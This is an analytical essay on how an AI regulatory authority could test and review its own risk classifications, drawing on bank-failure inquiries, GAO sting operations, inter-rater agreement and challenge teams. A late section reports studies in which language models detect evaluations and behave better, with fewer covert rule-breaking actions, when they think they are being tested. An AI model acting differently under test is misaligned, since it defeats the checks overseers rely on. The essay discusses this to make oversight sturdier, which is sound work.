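The internal reviewers thought social media had fueled the run, but an analysis that Starling commissioned found that 96% of the related social media activity came after the failure was already inevitable. Outsiders cannot check that figure because the Fed has not released the full first report. Starling's co-founder Erich Hoefer said the firm could not share it without its client's permission.

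### Who chose the reviewers

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Bowman of spending public money on "what appears to be her partisan friends" and called the first report an attempt to rewrite history. In the *American Banker* article *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) likewise argued that decisions by the Fed's Board had made the collapse possible.

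The Federal Reserve makes its case for hiring Starling on its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page. It says internal staff conducted the 2023 review with little time and a limited scope, and argues that distance allows a more objective view. It also says the new effort "is not about assigning blame", a phrase Bowman repeated in September. Starling's Stephen Scott promised "facts, not politics", but Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, found that observers had doubts.

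Both vice chairs had a stake in what the reviews found. Michael Barr, who ordered the 2023 review, had taken office in July 2022, and the reviewers placed part of the blame on policies from before then. Bowman was on the Board that adopted the tailoring rules in 2019, and Starling found that tailoring was not to blame. The 2023 reviewers also had a blind spot because they worked for the Fed. The think tank American Action Forum complained in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* that they had blamed the 2018 reform rather than inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases.

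None of this proves that either review was biased. But an outside firm is not independent if the official whose policies are in question selects it, pays it and decides what it may publish. The inspector general's review is the least dramatic of the four but the most useful, because a statute required it and set its questions, and the public can read it.

Neither vice chair waited for a full diagnosis before making changes. Barr announced plans for stricter capital and liquidity rules in the cover letter to the April 2023 report. By September 2026, Bowman had moved to cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%, with the final Starling report still months away. In response to the initial findings, the Fed now requires examination teams to send its supervision leaders a monthly report on matters where they were unsure whether to act. An AI authority could adopt the same requirement with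 little effort, without waiting for a failure.

### A false alarm and a missed danger

Intelligence and drug agencies have faced similar inquiries, in one case for reporting a danger that did not exist. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the main judgments. In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

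The commission traced the error to an assumption that Iraq still had banned weapons programs. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war and were determined not to repeat the mistake, so they read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. They also relied for much of the case on biological weapons on a single informant, code-named Curveball, whom American officers had not been able to question properly before the war. The commission had broad access to secret files, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

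Unlike bank reviewers, the US commission that investigated the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons also studied other cases, including Libya, where the agencies had been largely right about the weapons programs. Even so, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that the inquiries into the Iraq failure had judged too much by the outcome and made too few comparisons. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

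The main reform for analysts was a 2007 directive that required them to describe their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. Later rules assigned probability ranges to words such as "likely". A 2004 law also called for regular reviews of finished reports against such standards, so reviews no longer happen only after a disaster. But these reviews mostly check the analysts' methods rather than the accuracy of their conclusions.

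The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, is the opposite case. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but it was unclear whether Vioxx caused them or the older drug prevented them. The FDA's advisers recommended a warning in February 2001, and it was added to the label in April 2002. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo also found the risk.

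The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the whole drug safety system, not just this one drug. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006) found that the office that approved drugs had much more power than the one that monitored them afterward, and that the FDA had little authority to make companies act once a drug was on sale. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies and label changes, and required it to build the surveillance network that became Sentinel.

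The institute also wanted the FDA to review the safety data on every new kind of drug within five years of approval, whether or not anyone had complained. Congress adopted a related requirement, a summary of side-effect reports 18 months after approval or after 10,000 patients had taken the drug, whichever came later, but dropped it in 2016. Like random checks in the low tier, fixed reviews are easy to cut because most of them find no problems.

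### What hindsight does to reviewers

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told that an event had ended a certain way rated that ending as more predictable, whether or not it was the true one, and were largely unaware that being told had influenced them.

Hindsight bias is large enough to reverse a verdict. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Of those who judged before any flood, 24% said yes. Of those who learned that a flood had happened and judged whether the city had been negligent, 57% said it should have taken the precautions. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference. The Fed's reviewers and its inspector general both acknowledged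 writing with the benefit of hindsight, but this study suggests that acknowledging the bias does little to correct it.

Knowing the outcome of a case can bias even expert reviewers. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anesthesiologists descriptions of real cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else the same. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

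An AI authority can review a failure more fairly by hiding the outcome from the reviewers. Suppose five low-tier tools have caused harm. The authority takes their files as they stood on the day of classification, mixes them with 15 files on low-tier tools that later checks found harmless, and asks a panel to classify all 20. If the panel also puts the five in the low tier, the original classification was reasonable and the fault lies in the rules or the evidence.

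Suppose instead that the panel puts four of the five harmful tools in the high tier. Whether this reflects badly on the original classifier depends on how the panel rated the other 15. If it also moved up nine of them, it was merely stricter. Applied to all 800 low-tier systems in the running example, its standard would catch about 12 of the 15 dangerous ones but over-classify some 470 harmless ones, or about 39 for each dangerous system caught. If the panel moved up only one of the 15, that ratio falls to about four, and the original classifier probably overlooked something that others could see. These figures are rough because the panel reviewed so few files, but they are enough to tell the two situations apart.

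The method fails when a tool has been in the news, because every panelist will recognize it. The authority could recruit reviewers from another country or change the identifying details. Otherwise it has to rely on documents from the time, especially the prediction record. If a classifier wrote "3%, because the provider never tested for age," reviewers know the classifier saw the gap, and they can judge whether 3% was reasonable without guessing what the classifier was thinking.

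### Failures without successes to compare

A warning sign found in most failures may be just as common among systems that never did any harm. If reviewers find that four out of five harmful hiring tools had no test for age bias, the authority would be tempted to move every untested tool into the high tier, even though harmless tools may lack the test just as often.

How useful a missing test is as a warning sign depends on how many harmless systems also lack one. If 70% of the 785 harmless low-tier systems lack such a test, about 2% of untested systems are dangerous, hardly more than the 1.9% in the tier as a whole. If only 10% lack it, about 13% of untested systems are dangerous, and the sign is very useful. The reviewers can find out which case is closer to the truth by checking 30 random files on systems with no known trouble. They would expect about 21 untested systems in the first case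 and three in the second.

The Fed's internal reviewers wrote that it is quite difficult to apportion blame among several causes from a single event, and that reforms should also suit failures that have not happened yet. Reviewers could also help resolve the dispute over the 2018 law by comparing how long examiners took to downgrade weak banks before and after it, at banks that survived as well as those that failed. Most of the failures that Correia and colleagues studied came before 2018, which suggests that the slow recognition they found at least partly predates the law.

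Near misses, in which the authority came close to an error or caught one before anybody was hurt, are the easiest cases to compare with a failure. The file is usually intact, and staff have less reason to be defensive than after a disaster. A near miss may come to light when a provider finds in its own logs that a low-tier tool would have cut off a family's benefits if a clerk had not noticed, or when an inspector finds a dangerous system in a random check. Reviewers can also learn what worked, such as the clerk's intervention, which inquiries into catastrophes tend to overlook.

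### What should trigger a review of an AI authority

Material loss reviews of bank supervisors begin only after a loss, so they do not examine whether a supervisor burdened a sound bank. The Iraq inquiries, which examined an overestimated threat, are a rare exception, and they came only after a war. An AI authority that copied the banking rule would examine its conduct only after it had rated a system's risk too low. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the law periodically, but it sets no comparable trigger for reviewing how an authority handled its cases.

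The authority in the running example could use several triggers at once.

| Trigger | Error it can reveal | Expected reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious incident involving a low-tier system | Under-classification | About one every three years if one incident in ten is reported; three a year if all are |
| Dangerous system found in 100 random low-tier checks | Under-classification | About two |
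| Petition, appeal or court ruling that moves a system down | Over-classification | Unknown |
| Near miss that a provider or inspector reports | Mostly under-classification | Unknown |
| Ten random classifications with no known problem, five from each tier | Both | Ten |

Most of these reviews can be short. Two people who did not classify the system can read the file, compare it with the prediction record and write a few pages on what information the classifier had and lacked. If each person spends three working days on a review, 15 reviews would take 90 days a year, less than a quarter of the 400 that the authority spends on its high-tier systems.

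The authority also needs a trigger for review when it repeatedly over-classifies systems. If its error rate has not changed, reviewers who re-examine 50 high-tier systems should judge about 39 of them harmless. A result of 45 or more would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times, so it would justify reviewing how the authority sets the threshold for the high tier. Another trigger could be a comparable country keeping a type of product in a lower tier for three years without a serious incident, provided that country collects incident reports.

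A full inquiry should be rare. Sensible grounds would be a death, harm to more than 1,000 people, or three incidents in two years among systems that classifiers cleared for the same reason. The third matters most for correcting errors, because a faulty reason affects every file that relies on it. Since the authority might dispute whether a case qualifies, a national audit office or a parliamentary committee should also be able to start an inquiry, as the Treasury can in Britain.

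The audit office should also choose the reviewers, who should be able to read emails and rating discussions, as the Federal Reserve's inspector general did after Silicon Valley Bank failed. That case suggests two deadlines. Within three months, the reviewers would report what happened and which other systems might have the same fault, because those systems could already be doing harm. They would have a year to report on the causes, which would give them time to study comparison cases and, where possible, to assess them without knowing the outcomes. The law should require them to publish both reports, with trade secrets removed, without asking permission from the officials they investigated.

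## Testing the oversight body before a failure

Besides reviewing the few files that went wrong after a failure, an oversight body can test its own judgment while nothing seems to be wrong. It can mix planted submissions with known right answers in among the real ones, without telling reviewers which are planted, to measure how often they are right. It can give the same real file to two reviewers and compare their answers to see how much the result depends on the reviewer. It can also assign a team to argue against its official judgments to test whether the reasons for them hold up.

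### A company that existed only on paper

The best public record of planted cases comes from the GAO, Congress's auditor. One agency it tested was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the use of radioactive material in medicine, industry and research and lets most states issue the licenses themselves. In 2003, the GAO warned that terrorists could exploit the licensing process. In late 2006, the NRC sent license examiners new guidance.

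GAO then tested whether the guidance worked and reported the result in *Nuclear Security* (2007). Its investigators registered two companies that existed only on paper and sent almost identical license applications to the NRC and to one state. The NRC granted a license in about four weeks. The state's examiner asked to visit the company's office first, and GAO withdrew that application because there was no office.

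The rules explain most of the difference. The NRC's guidance let examiners skip its 12 screening checks if they saw no reason for suspicion, while the state required a visit before every new license. A well-made false application raises no suspicion, so examiners were likely to skip the checks in the cases that needed them. The NRC suspended licensing on 1 June 2007, the day GAO told it the result. Eleven days later it issued stricter guidance, which generally required a visit or a face-to-face meeting. GAO has since recorded all three of its recommendations as implemented.

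GAO's *Nuclear Security* report of 2016 describes a repeat of the test with three invented companies, each with an empty rented office. Officials visited all three and turned two down. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances without looking closely, and GAO got its license. The NRC (2016) found that the staff who issued it had skipped required steps, while the two licensing offices that refused had followed them all. The state revoked the license, and the NRC arranged training on site visits.

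In 2007 the rule let examiners skip the visit, and by 2016 the rule was better but one office didn't follow it. An AI authority can tell these faults apart only if its reviewers log their steps as well as their answers. More training won't help much if the reviewers followed every step and still misclassified the planted case.

GAO's tests were good at locating faults but too small to measure improvement. With two refusals in three attempts, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

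GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) later tested a different weak point, the vendors who sell the material. Two vendors sold to shell companies that held forged licenses. The NRC noted in its response that a third order failed because the forgery was discovered. By GAO's count, this was the fourth such investigation since 2006. GAO asked the NRC to make vendors check every license of this type with the regulator. The NRC drafted a rule, but its commissioners could not reach a decision on it in March 2024 and had taken no further action by March 2026. By contrast, the NRC rewrote its own guidance within eleven days in 2007. An authority should expect planted cases to change its internal procedures much faster than the rules it imposes on companies.

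### One sham study and three ethics boards

In the United States, researchers need an ethics board's approval to test an experimental drug or device on people. For GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators made up a device for healing after surgery, wrote a vague plan for testing it on women, and sent the plan to three commercial boards. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices.

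One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits and described the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe". Another voted unanimously to reject it, and one of its members called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". An employee of the third board called it "junk". Because all three boards saw the same plan, the result shows how much a study's approval depended on which board a company picked. GAO had chosen boards with light paperwork, so the result does not show that a third of all boards would have approved the plan.

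GAO also registered a fictitious ethics board, which the Department of Health and Human Services listed in an official directory. Department officials told GAO that nobody there checks whether registrations are factual, and that judging the adequacy of the boards would take more staff.

The FDA examined the file and concluded that Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, had not determined whether the risks were reasonable. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new subjects into ongoing ones. The FDA added that it had no specific knowledge of inadequate protection in any study Coast had reviewed before. Less than two weeks later, Outsourcing-Pharma's *Coast IRB closes doors after GAO sting* (2009) reported that the company was shutting down and moving about 300 trials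 to other boards. The trade publication BioWorld reported that Coast accused GAO of mail and wire fraud and of forging a medical license.

The wider system changed less. Fourteen years later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that one of the two responsible federal offices aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, though the country had about 2,300 boards. Neither office had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. GAO suggested several ways to find out, including mock study plans, which are planted cases. By June 2024, the two offices had formed a working group and were collecting opinions.

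An AI authority that tests its own offices with planted cases should have a clear legal mandate to do so, tell staff that such cases will come without saying when, and report only pooled results. One bad answer is a good reason to look into the organization, but a poor basis for judging the employee who gave it. The authority should also keep fictitious products out of public registers and away from real customers.

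All of GAO's planted cases were dangerous or fraudulent, so a regulator that refused everyone would have passed all of these tests. An AI authority that copied the method unchanged would push its reviewers toward the high tier. About half of its planted cases should be harmless, such as a tool that sorts school applications by grade but sounds alarming in the provider's description.

### How many planted cases the authority needs

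In the running example, the authority catches 75% of the dangerous systems. Suppose it retrains its staff and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 90%. It plants dangerous cases and decides beforehand how many the staff must catch.

| Dangerous cases planted | Pass mark | Chance of passing if the rate is still 75% | Chance of passing if the rate is now 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 24% | 74% |
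| 20 | 18 | 9% | 68% |
| 40 | 35 | 4% | 79% |
| 100 | 83 | 4% | 99% |

Ten cases are too few, because staff who had learned nothing would pass about one time in four. Forty cases distinguish the two rates fairly well, though staff who had reached 90% would still fail one time in five. These figures assume the authority already knows its old rate. If it has to measure that rate with planted cases too, it needs about 100 before the training and 100 after for a similar chance of detecting the improvement.

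Forty test cases would take 280 working days if each convincing file takes five days to prepare and two to review. The authority spends 400 days a year on its whole high tier. It can reduce the work by adapting old files whose correct classification later became clear, with names and details changed.

Forty planted cases would also distort the work they are supposed to measure. If 200 genuine files arrive in a year and 6% are dangerous, reviewers would normally see 12 dangerous files. Adding 40 would raise the dangerous share to 22%, and people find things more easily when those things are common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a file differs from searching an image, but a reviewer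 who has met nothing dangerous for months probably also reads less carefully. Ten planted cases a year would raise the dangerous share only to about 10%, but the authority would then need four years to collect its forty, and some of the staff would have left by then.

The rate at which an authority catches planted errors applies only to cases like the planted ones. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) used a very easy case. It asked participants to check AI-generated risk labels, planted one that was obviously wrong (a social scoring system with facial recognition labeled as low risk), and discarded the answers of anyone who failed to correct it. This is a sensible way to identify inattentive participants, but it would not show whether an authority can classify a borderline case, such as a ranking tool whose provider calls it preparatory. An authority that catches 90% of easy errors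 could still catch only 50% of borderline ones.

### Giving the same file to two reviewers

Having two reviewers classify the same real file tests their consistency without requiring anyone to know the right answer. Suppose two reviewers classify the same 100 files without seeing each other's answers and agree on 80, partly by chance. If each put 20 files in the high tier at random and the rest in the low tier, they would both choose "high" for about 4 files (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) and "low" for about 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100), so they would agree on about 68 without reading any of them.

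Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement that luck leaves over the reviewers achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.80 and expected chance agreement of 0.68, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same 80 agreements can give very different kappas, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance.

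| Files each reviewer puts in the high tier | Both say high | Both say low | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 70 | 68% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, the reviewers never agree that a system belongs in the high tier, yet an authority could truthfully report 80% agreement. The middle row has the same share of high-tier systems as the running example. In that row, 30 files received a high-tier rating from at least one reviewer, and the reviewers agreed on only 10 of those.

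A hundred files give only a rough figure. For the middle row, the uncertainty runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. The usual labels for levels of agreement don't help much either. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the AI Act's provisions into three types, and the paper calls their kappa of 0.69 "substantial". In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged each excerpt of technical documentation against the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for more than two raters and missing answers. That paper calls the agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions. An authority should publish the table behind its kappa so that readers don't have to rely on the label.

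Disagreement between two reviewers also gives a minimum error rate, even when nobody knows the correct classifications. If there are only two tiers, exactly one reviewer is wrong each time they disagree, so 20 disagreements mean at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, or 10%. Disagreement doesn't give a maximum error rate, because both reviewers may be wrong on any number of the cases where they agree.

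A second reading of 100 files takes about 200 working days, which is modest extra work because the first reading happens anyway and nobody has to invent test files. The main practical weakness is that reviewers talk to each other. If the second reviewer can see who handled a file first, or knows that a certain colleague is strict, the second answer is no longer independent.

Bank supervision offers a natural version of the test. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, under the same rating rules. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that the two groups gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The two groups could see each other's earlier ratings, so the test was not blind, and some differences may reflect changes at the bank between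 visits. But a consistent gap in one direction across many banks is more likely to come from different thresholds than from random scatter. Staff can fix a threshold gap by agreeing on a cost ratio, while scatter calls for clearer criteria or better files.

### How practitioners classify systems under the AI Act

No public study seems to have had officials independently classify the same AI systems under the Act. The available studies tested researchers, lawyers and company staff, so they show how hard the rules are to apply but don't measure how well regulators apply them.

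*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a blind repeat. In the study, 16 people who work in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, read short descriptions of eight systems and sorted them into the four risk levels of the Act's 2021 draft. Each person classified four systems using only the legal text and the other four using a decision tree, a chart of up to 12 questions that leads to a risk level. Four of the eight systems came from the draft, so their risk levels were known. The other four came from literature that describes them as difficult.

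| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the four clear systems | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement on the clear systems (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on the difficult systems | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The tree added only two correct answers on the clear systems, one from lawyers and one from non-lawyers. Eight people judged each system under each condition, which gave 32 answers per condition on the clear systems, of which 21 were right without the tree and 23 with it. The errors and disagreement are more informative than this gain. About three in ten answers were wrong even on systems that the draft mentions by name, and agreement on the difficult ones was close to chance. Hanif and colleagues treat an alpha below 0.67 as too low even for tentative conclusions.

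Participants disagreed for several reasons. A system that reads patients' emotions belonged in the high-risk class, but nearly half of the participants put it in the limited-risk class because they thought it would do no significant harm to fundamental rights. Some participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. Several asked for facts missing from the descriptions, such as what data the system used and for what purpose. An extra sentence in the description might have settled some of these cases, but others would have needed a clearer law.

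*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports a similar result for two open-source systems. All five experts classified a hiring tool as high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two experts commented that the documentation alone was not enough to apply the biometric categorization rule that decided the tier. An authority that gets such a split should ask the provider for the missing facts before repeating the test, because training reviewers will not supply them.

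The company study *Self-Service or Not?* asked 78 participants to classify systems from their own work under the final Act. It measured their confidence, but not their agreement or accuracy. Nine were confused about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. Participants rated access to an expert as the most useful help, but only 6 of the 67 who worked alone clicked on the contact details. They used definitions and worked examples far more often. The study recommends an official catalog of classified examples, which would probably also reduce disagreement among officials.

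Systems with an uncertain tier may be common. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023), a study by a German industry initiative, classified 106 business systems under the draft rules. It found 19 high-risk, 44 low-risk, one possibly prohibited and 42 unclear. Suppose two careful reviewers agreed on every clear system, but one put all the unclear ones in the high tier and the other put them all in the low tier. They would agree on 60% of the systems, with a kappa of only 0.28. The final Act and the Commission's draft guidelines settle some of these doubts, so the unclear share should now be lower, though nobody seems to have repeated the count.

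### Teams paid to disagree

A challenge team builds the best case against the official judgment. It can expose an assumption that all the reviewers share, which repeated files cannot. But somebody still has to decide whether the team's arguments are right.

The best-known example is Team B. In 1976, critics in Washington thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts see the same secret data and write competing estimates. Three panels covered missile accuracy, air defense and Soviet strategic aims. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on aims, which concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

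Much of that panel's report was wrong. *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (Anne Hessing Cahn, 1993) notes that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines but suggested that one might exist anyway. According to a 1989 CIA review, the agency's regular estimates were also too high, so the panel's challenge pushed an already exaggerated judgment further in the wrong direction.

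In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the exercise because its members represented one side of the debate. An AI authority would repeat the mistake if it staffed its challenge team only with industry lawyers, or only with campaigners who want every system in the high tier. Neither the authority's managers nor its critics should choose the members. The team should also have to challenge classifications that may be too high as well as those that may be too low.

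In 1973, Israel's military intelligence service held to the view that Egypt would not attack, and the Egyptian and Syrian armies took the country by surprise. Afterward the service set up a small, permanent devil's advocate unit whose design was, on paper, close to ideal. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's experienced officers wrote papers against the service's own assessments and sent them straight to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers.

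The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The service had judged that Hamas did not want a war. Israeli media later reported that the unit's head had questioned this view in writing in the weeks before the attack. If so, the unit did its job, but the service did not change its judgment. Some analysts also dissented on their own. Bergman and Goldman (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

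This one failure doesn't show that the unit was useless, because any wrong assessments it corrected over fifty years left no disaster to investigate. It does show that access to senior leaders is not enough. A devil's advocate has to object, so an objection from one carries little information. An authority can make a challenge harder to ignore by requiring the decision-maker to answer it in writing, with a probability, before the classification becomes final.

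Experiments suggest that assigned dissent is weaker than sincere dissent. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, had 201 employees and managers make a business decision in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while others included a member who disagreed. Some groups also had to use a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported what they already preferred, and sincere disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate role, and the sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them.

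Assigned dissent seems better than none. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply following an expert's advice. Most of these studies used students or short exercises with invented problems, so they are only a rough guide to an office where the same people argue for years.

Some agencies try to use a written method to get the benefits of a challenge. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, which CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against each one, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. For an AI system used in hiring, the explanations might be that the recruiter decides or that the ranking determines the outcome, and the logs would be evidence against one of them.

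The method has done poorly in tests. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 analysts a problem with a calculable answer. Analysts who had trained in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. Correcting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation bias in complex analyses*, found that the method reduced bias only among people without professional experience in analysis. An AI authority might use the method to train new staff, but averaging the separate probabilities of several reviewers is a better use of experienced people's time.

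A team that objects to everything will also usually be wrong. Suppose it picks 40 low-tier classifications a year at random and argues that each system belongs in the high tier. On average, fewer than one of the 40 systems will be dangerous (40 × 15/800 = 0.75), so about 39 of the team's papers will be wrong however well it argues, and colleagues will stop reading them. The team would do better to choose classifications it doubts and give the probability that each is wrong, which the authority can score like any other prediction.

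A standing team also takes more staff time than any of the other tests. Two full-time people work about 440 days a year, more than the authority spends on its high tier. Repeated files can provide dissent with less work. If two reviewers disagree on 20 files out of 100, each of those 20 files has already been read by two people who sincerely hold opposite views. The authority can ask both to write a page and give the two pages, without names, to a third reviewer. The challenge team can then be small and concentrate on beliefs the reviewers share, such as the belief that a human who signs off on a decision has really made it.

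### Tests that expire and systems that notice them

Planted cases go out of date quickly for an AI authority because the law, the products and the reviewers' tools all change, whereas a drug regulator's can stay useful for years. For example, the right answer for an AI function that only assists a machine's operator may have changed when lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. If nobody updates the answer key, the authority will count a correct answer as an error. The authority therefore needs to date each case and recheck its answer before every use.

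A planted case also stops being a useful test once reviewers know it, so the authority cannot take planted cases from the official catalog of examples that would help reviewers agree. Reviewers who ask an AI model for help add to this problem, because the model may have been trained on a published case and repeat the answer. The authority should therefore keep some of its test files off the internet and retire any file that reviewers have discussed.

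The most awkward difference is that the product itself may react to the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars used ordinary software to detect emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on during them. An AI model can do something similar without its provider intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models sorted 1,000 records into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

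A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that models were less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Most products that an authority classifies are too simple to recognize a test, but a hiring assistant built on a large general-purpose model may not be.

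Two reviewers who run the same tests on such a system will see the same good behavior, so they will agree and may both be wrong. A planted case can also make an accurate reviewer look wrong. If the authority builds a tool with a hidden age bias, but the tool ranks fairly whenever the CVs look artificial, a reviewer who reports no bias has described accurately what happened. The authority should confirm that the flaw appears under the reviewers' test conditions before it counts a miss. For real systems, reviewers can compare the test results with customer logs, which contain fewer signs of a test. If a ranking tool treats older applicants fairly in the inspector's trial but an employer's records show it rejecting them, it needs a closer look, whatever both reviewers concluded from the trial.

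## Changing a classification and protecting those who report errors

An oversight body can know that a system is in the wrong tier and still leave it there for years. The FDA knew which of its older high-risk device types were waiting for a final class, but did not finish classifying them until 24 years after its legal deadline.

In the running example, the high-tier duties cut a dangerous system's yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%. If one faulty rule had put all 15 dangerous systems in the low tier, each year of delay in fixing it would add one or two serious incidents. Each year of delay in moving a harmless system down costs its provider money and takes up two working days of the authority's time.

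### From a doubt to a new tier

Anyone should be able to propose a change to a classification, including the provider, a customer, a rejected applicant or one of the authority's own reviewers. The authority can ask them for a few specific facts without requiring them to use a lawyer. If 100 proposals arrive in a year and a first look at each takes half a day, the first looks will take 50 working days, an eighth of the time the authority spends on its high tier.

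An authority should need little evidence to open a file and more to change a system's tier. The published cost ratio determines how much more. A ratio of 19, for example, puts the threshold at a 5% chance that the system is dangerous. Officials will be tempted to demand stronger proof for moving systems down. An authority that moves systems up when the chance is above 5%, but down only when it is below 1%, is using a ratio of 19 in one direction and 99 in the other. A small gap is sensible because every move costs money. Moving systems up above 6% and down below 4% would stop a borderline product from changing tier whenever someone revises an estimate.

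Some measures need to take effect before the authority decides whether to reclassify a system. While it reviews a low-tier system, the authority can require the provider to keep its logs, report incidents and warn customers. These measures cost little and are easy to undo. Stopping sales is expensive and hard to undo, so it should require evidence of serious and continuing harm. If a high-tier system under review looks harmless, the authority can start lifting the provider's duties in stages.

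The authority could give itself 30 days to decide whether to open a file and six months to decide the tier, with one extension if it publishes the reason. If it misses a deadline, the case should go to an outside panel, as with an overdue review.

The published decision should give the probability, the main evidence and the facts that would reverse it. Other providers can then see whether their own products' classifications rest on the same reasoning. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, contains a useful model for reopening cases. The AI Office can end an investigation by making a company's promises binding, and may reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Those grounds would suit a classification with little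 change.

### What the AI Act allows

Article 80 lets a national authority overrule a provider's claim that its system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 80*, an authority that disagrees orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the system is used outside the authority's territory, the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states. If the provider does not comply, the authority takes provisional measures, which under Article 79 can include withdrawing the system from the market.

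This procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, but the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems start only in December 2027. Until then, an authority can tell a provider that its hiring tool is in the wrong risk tier but cannot enforce those requirements.

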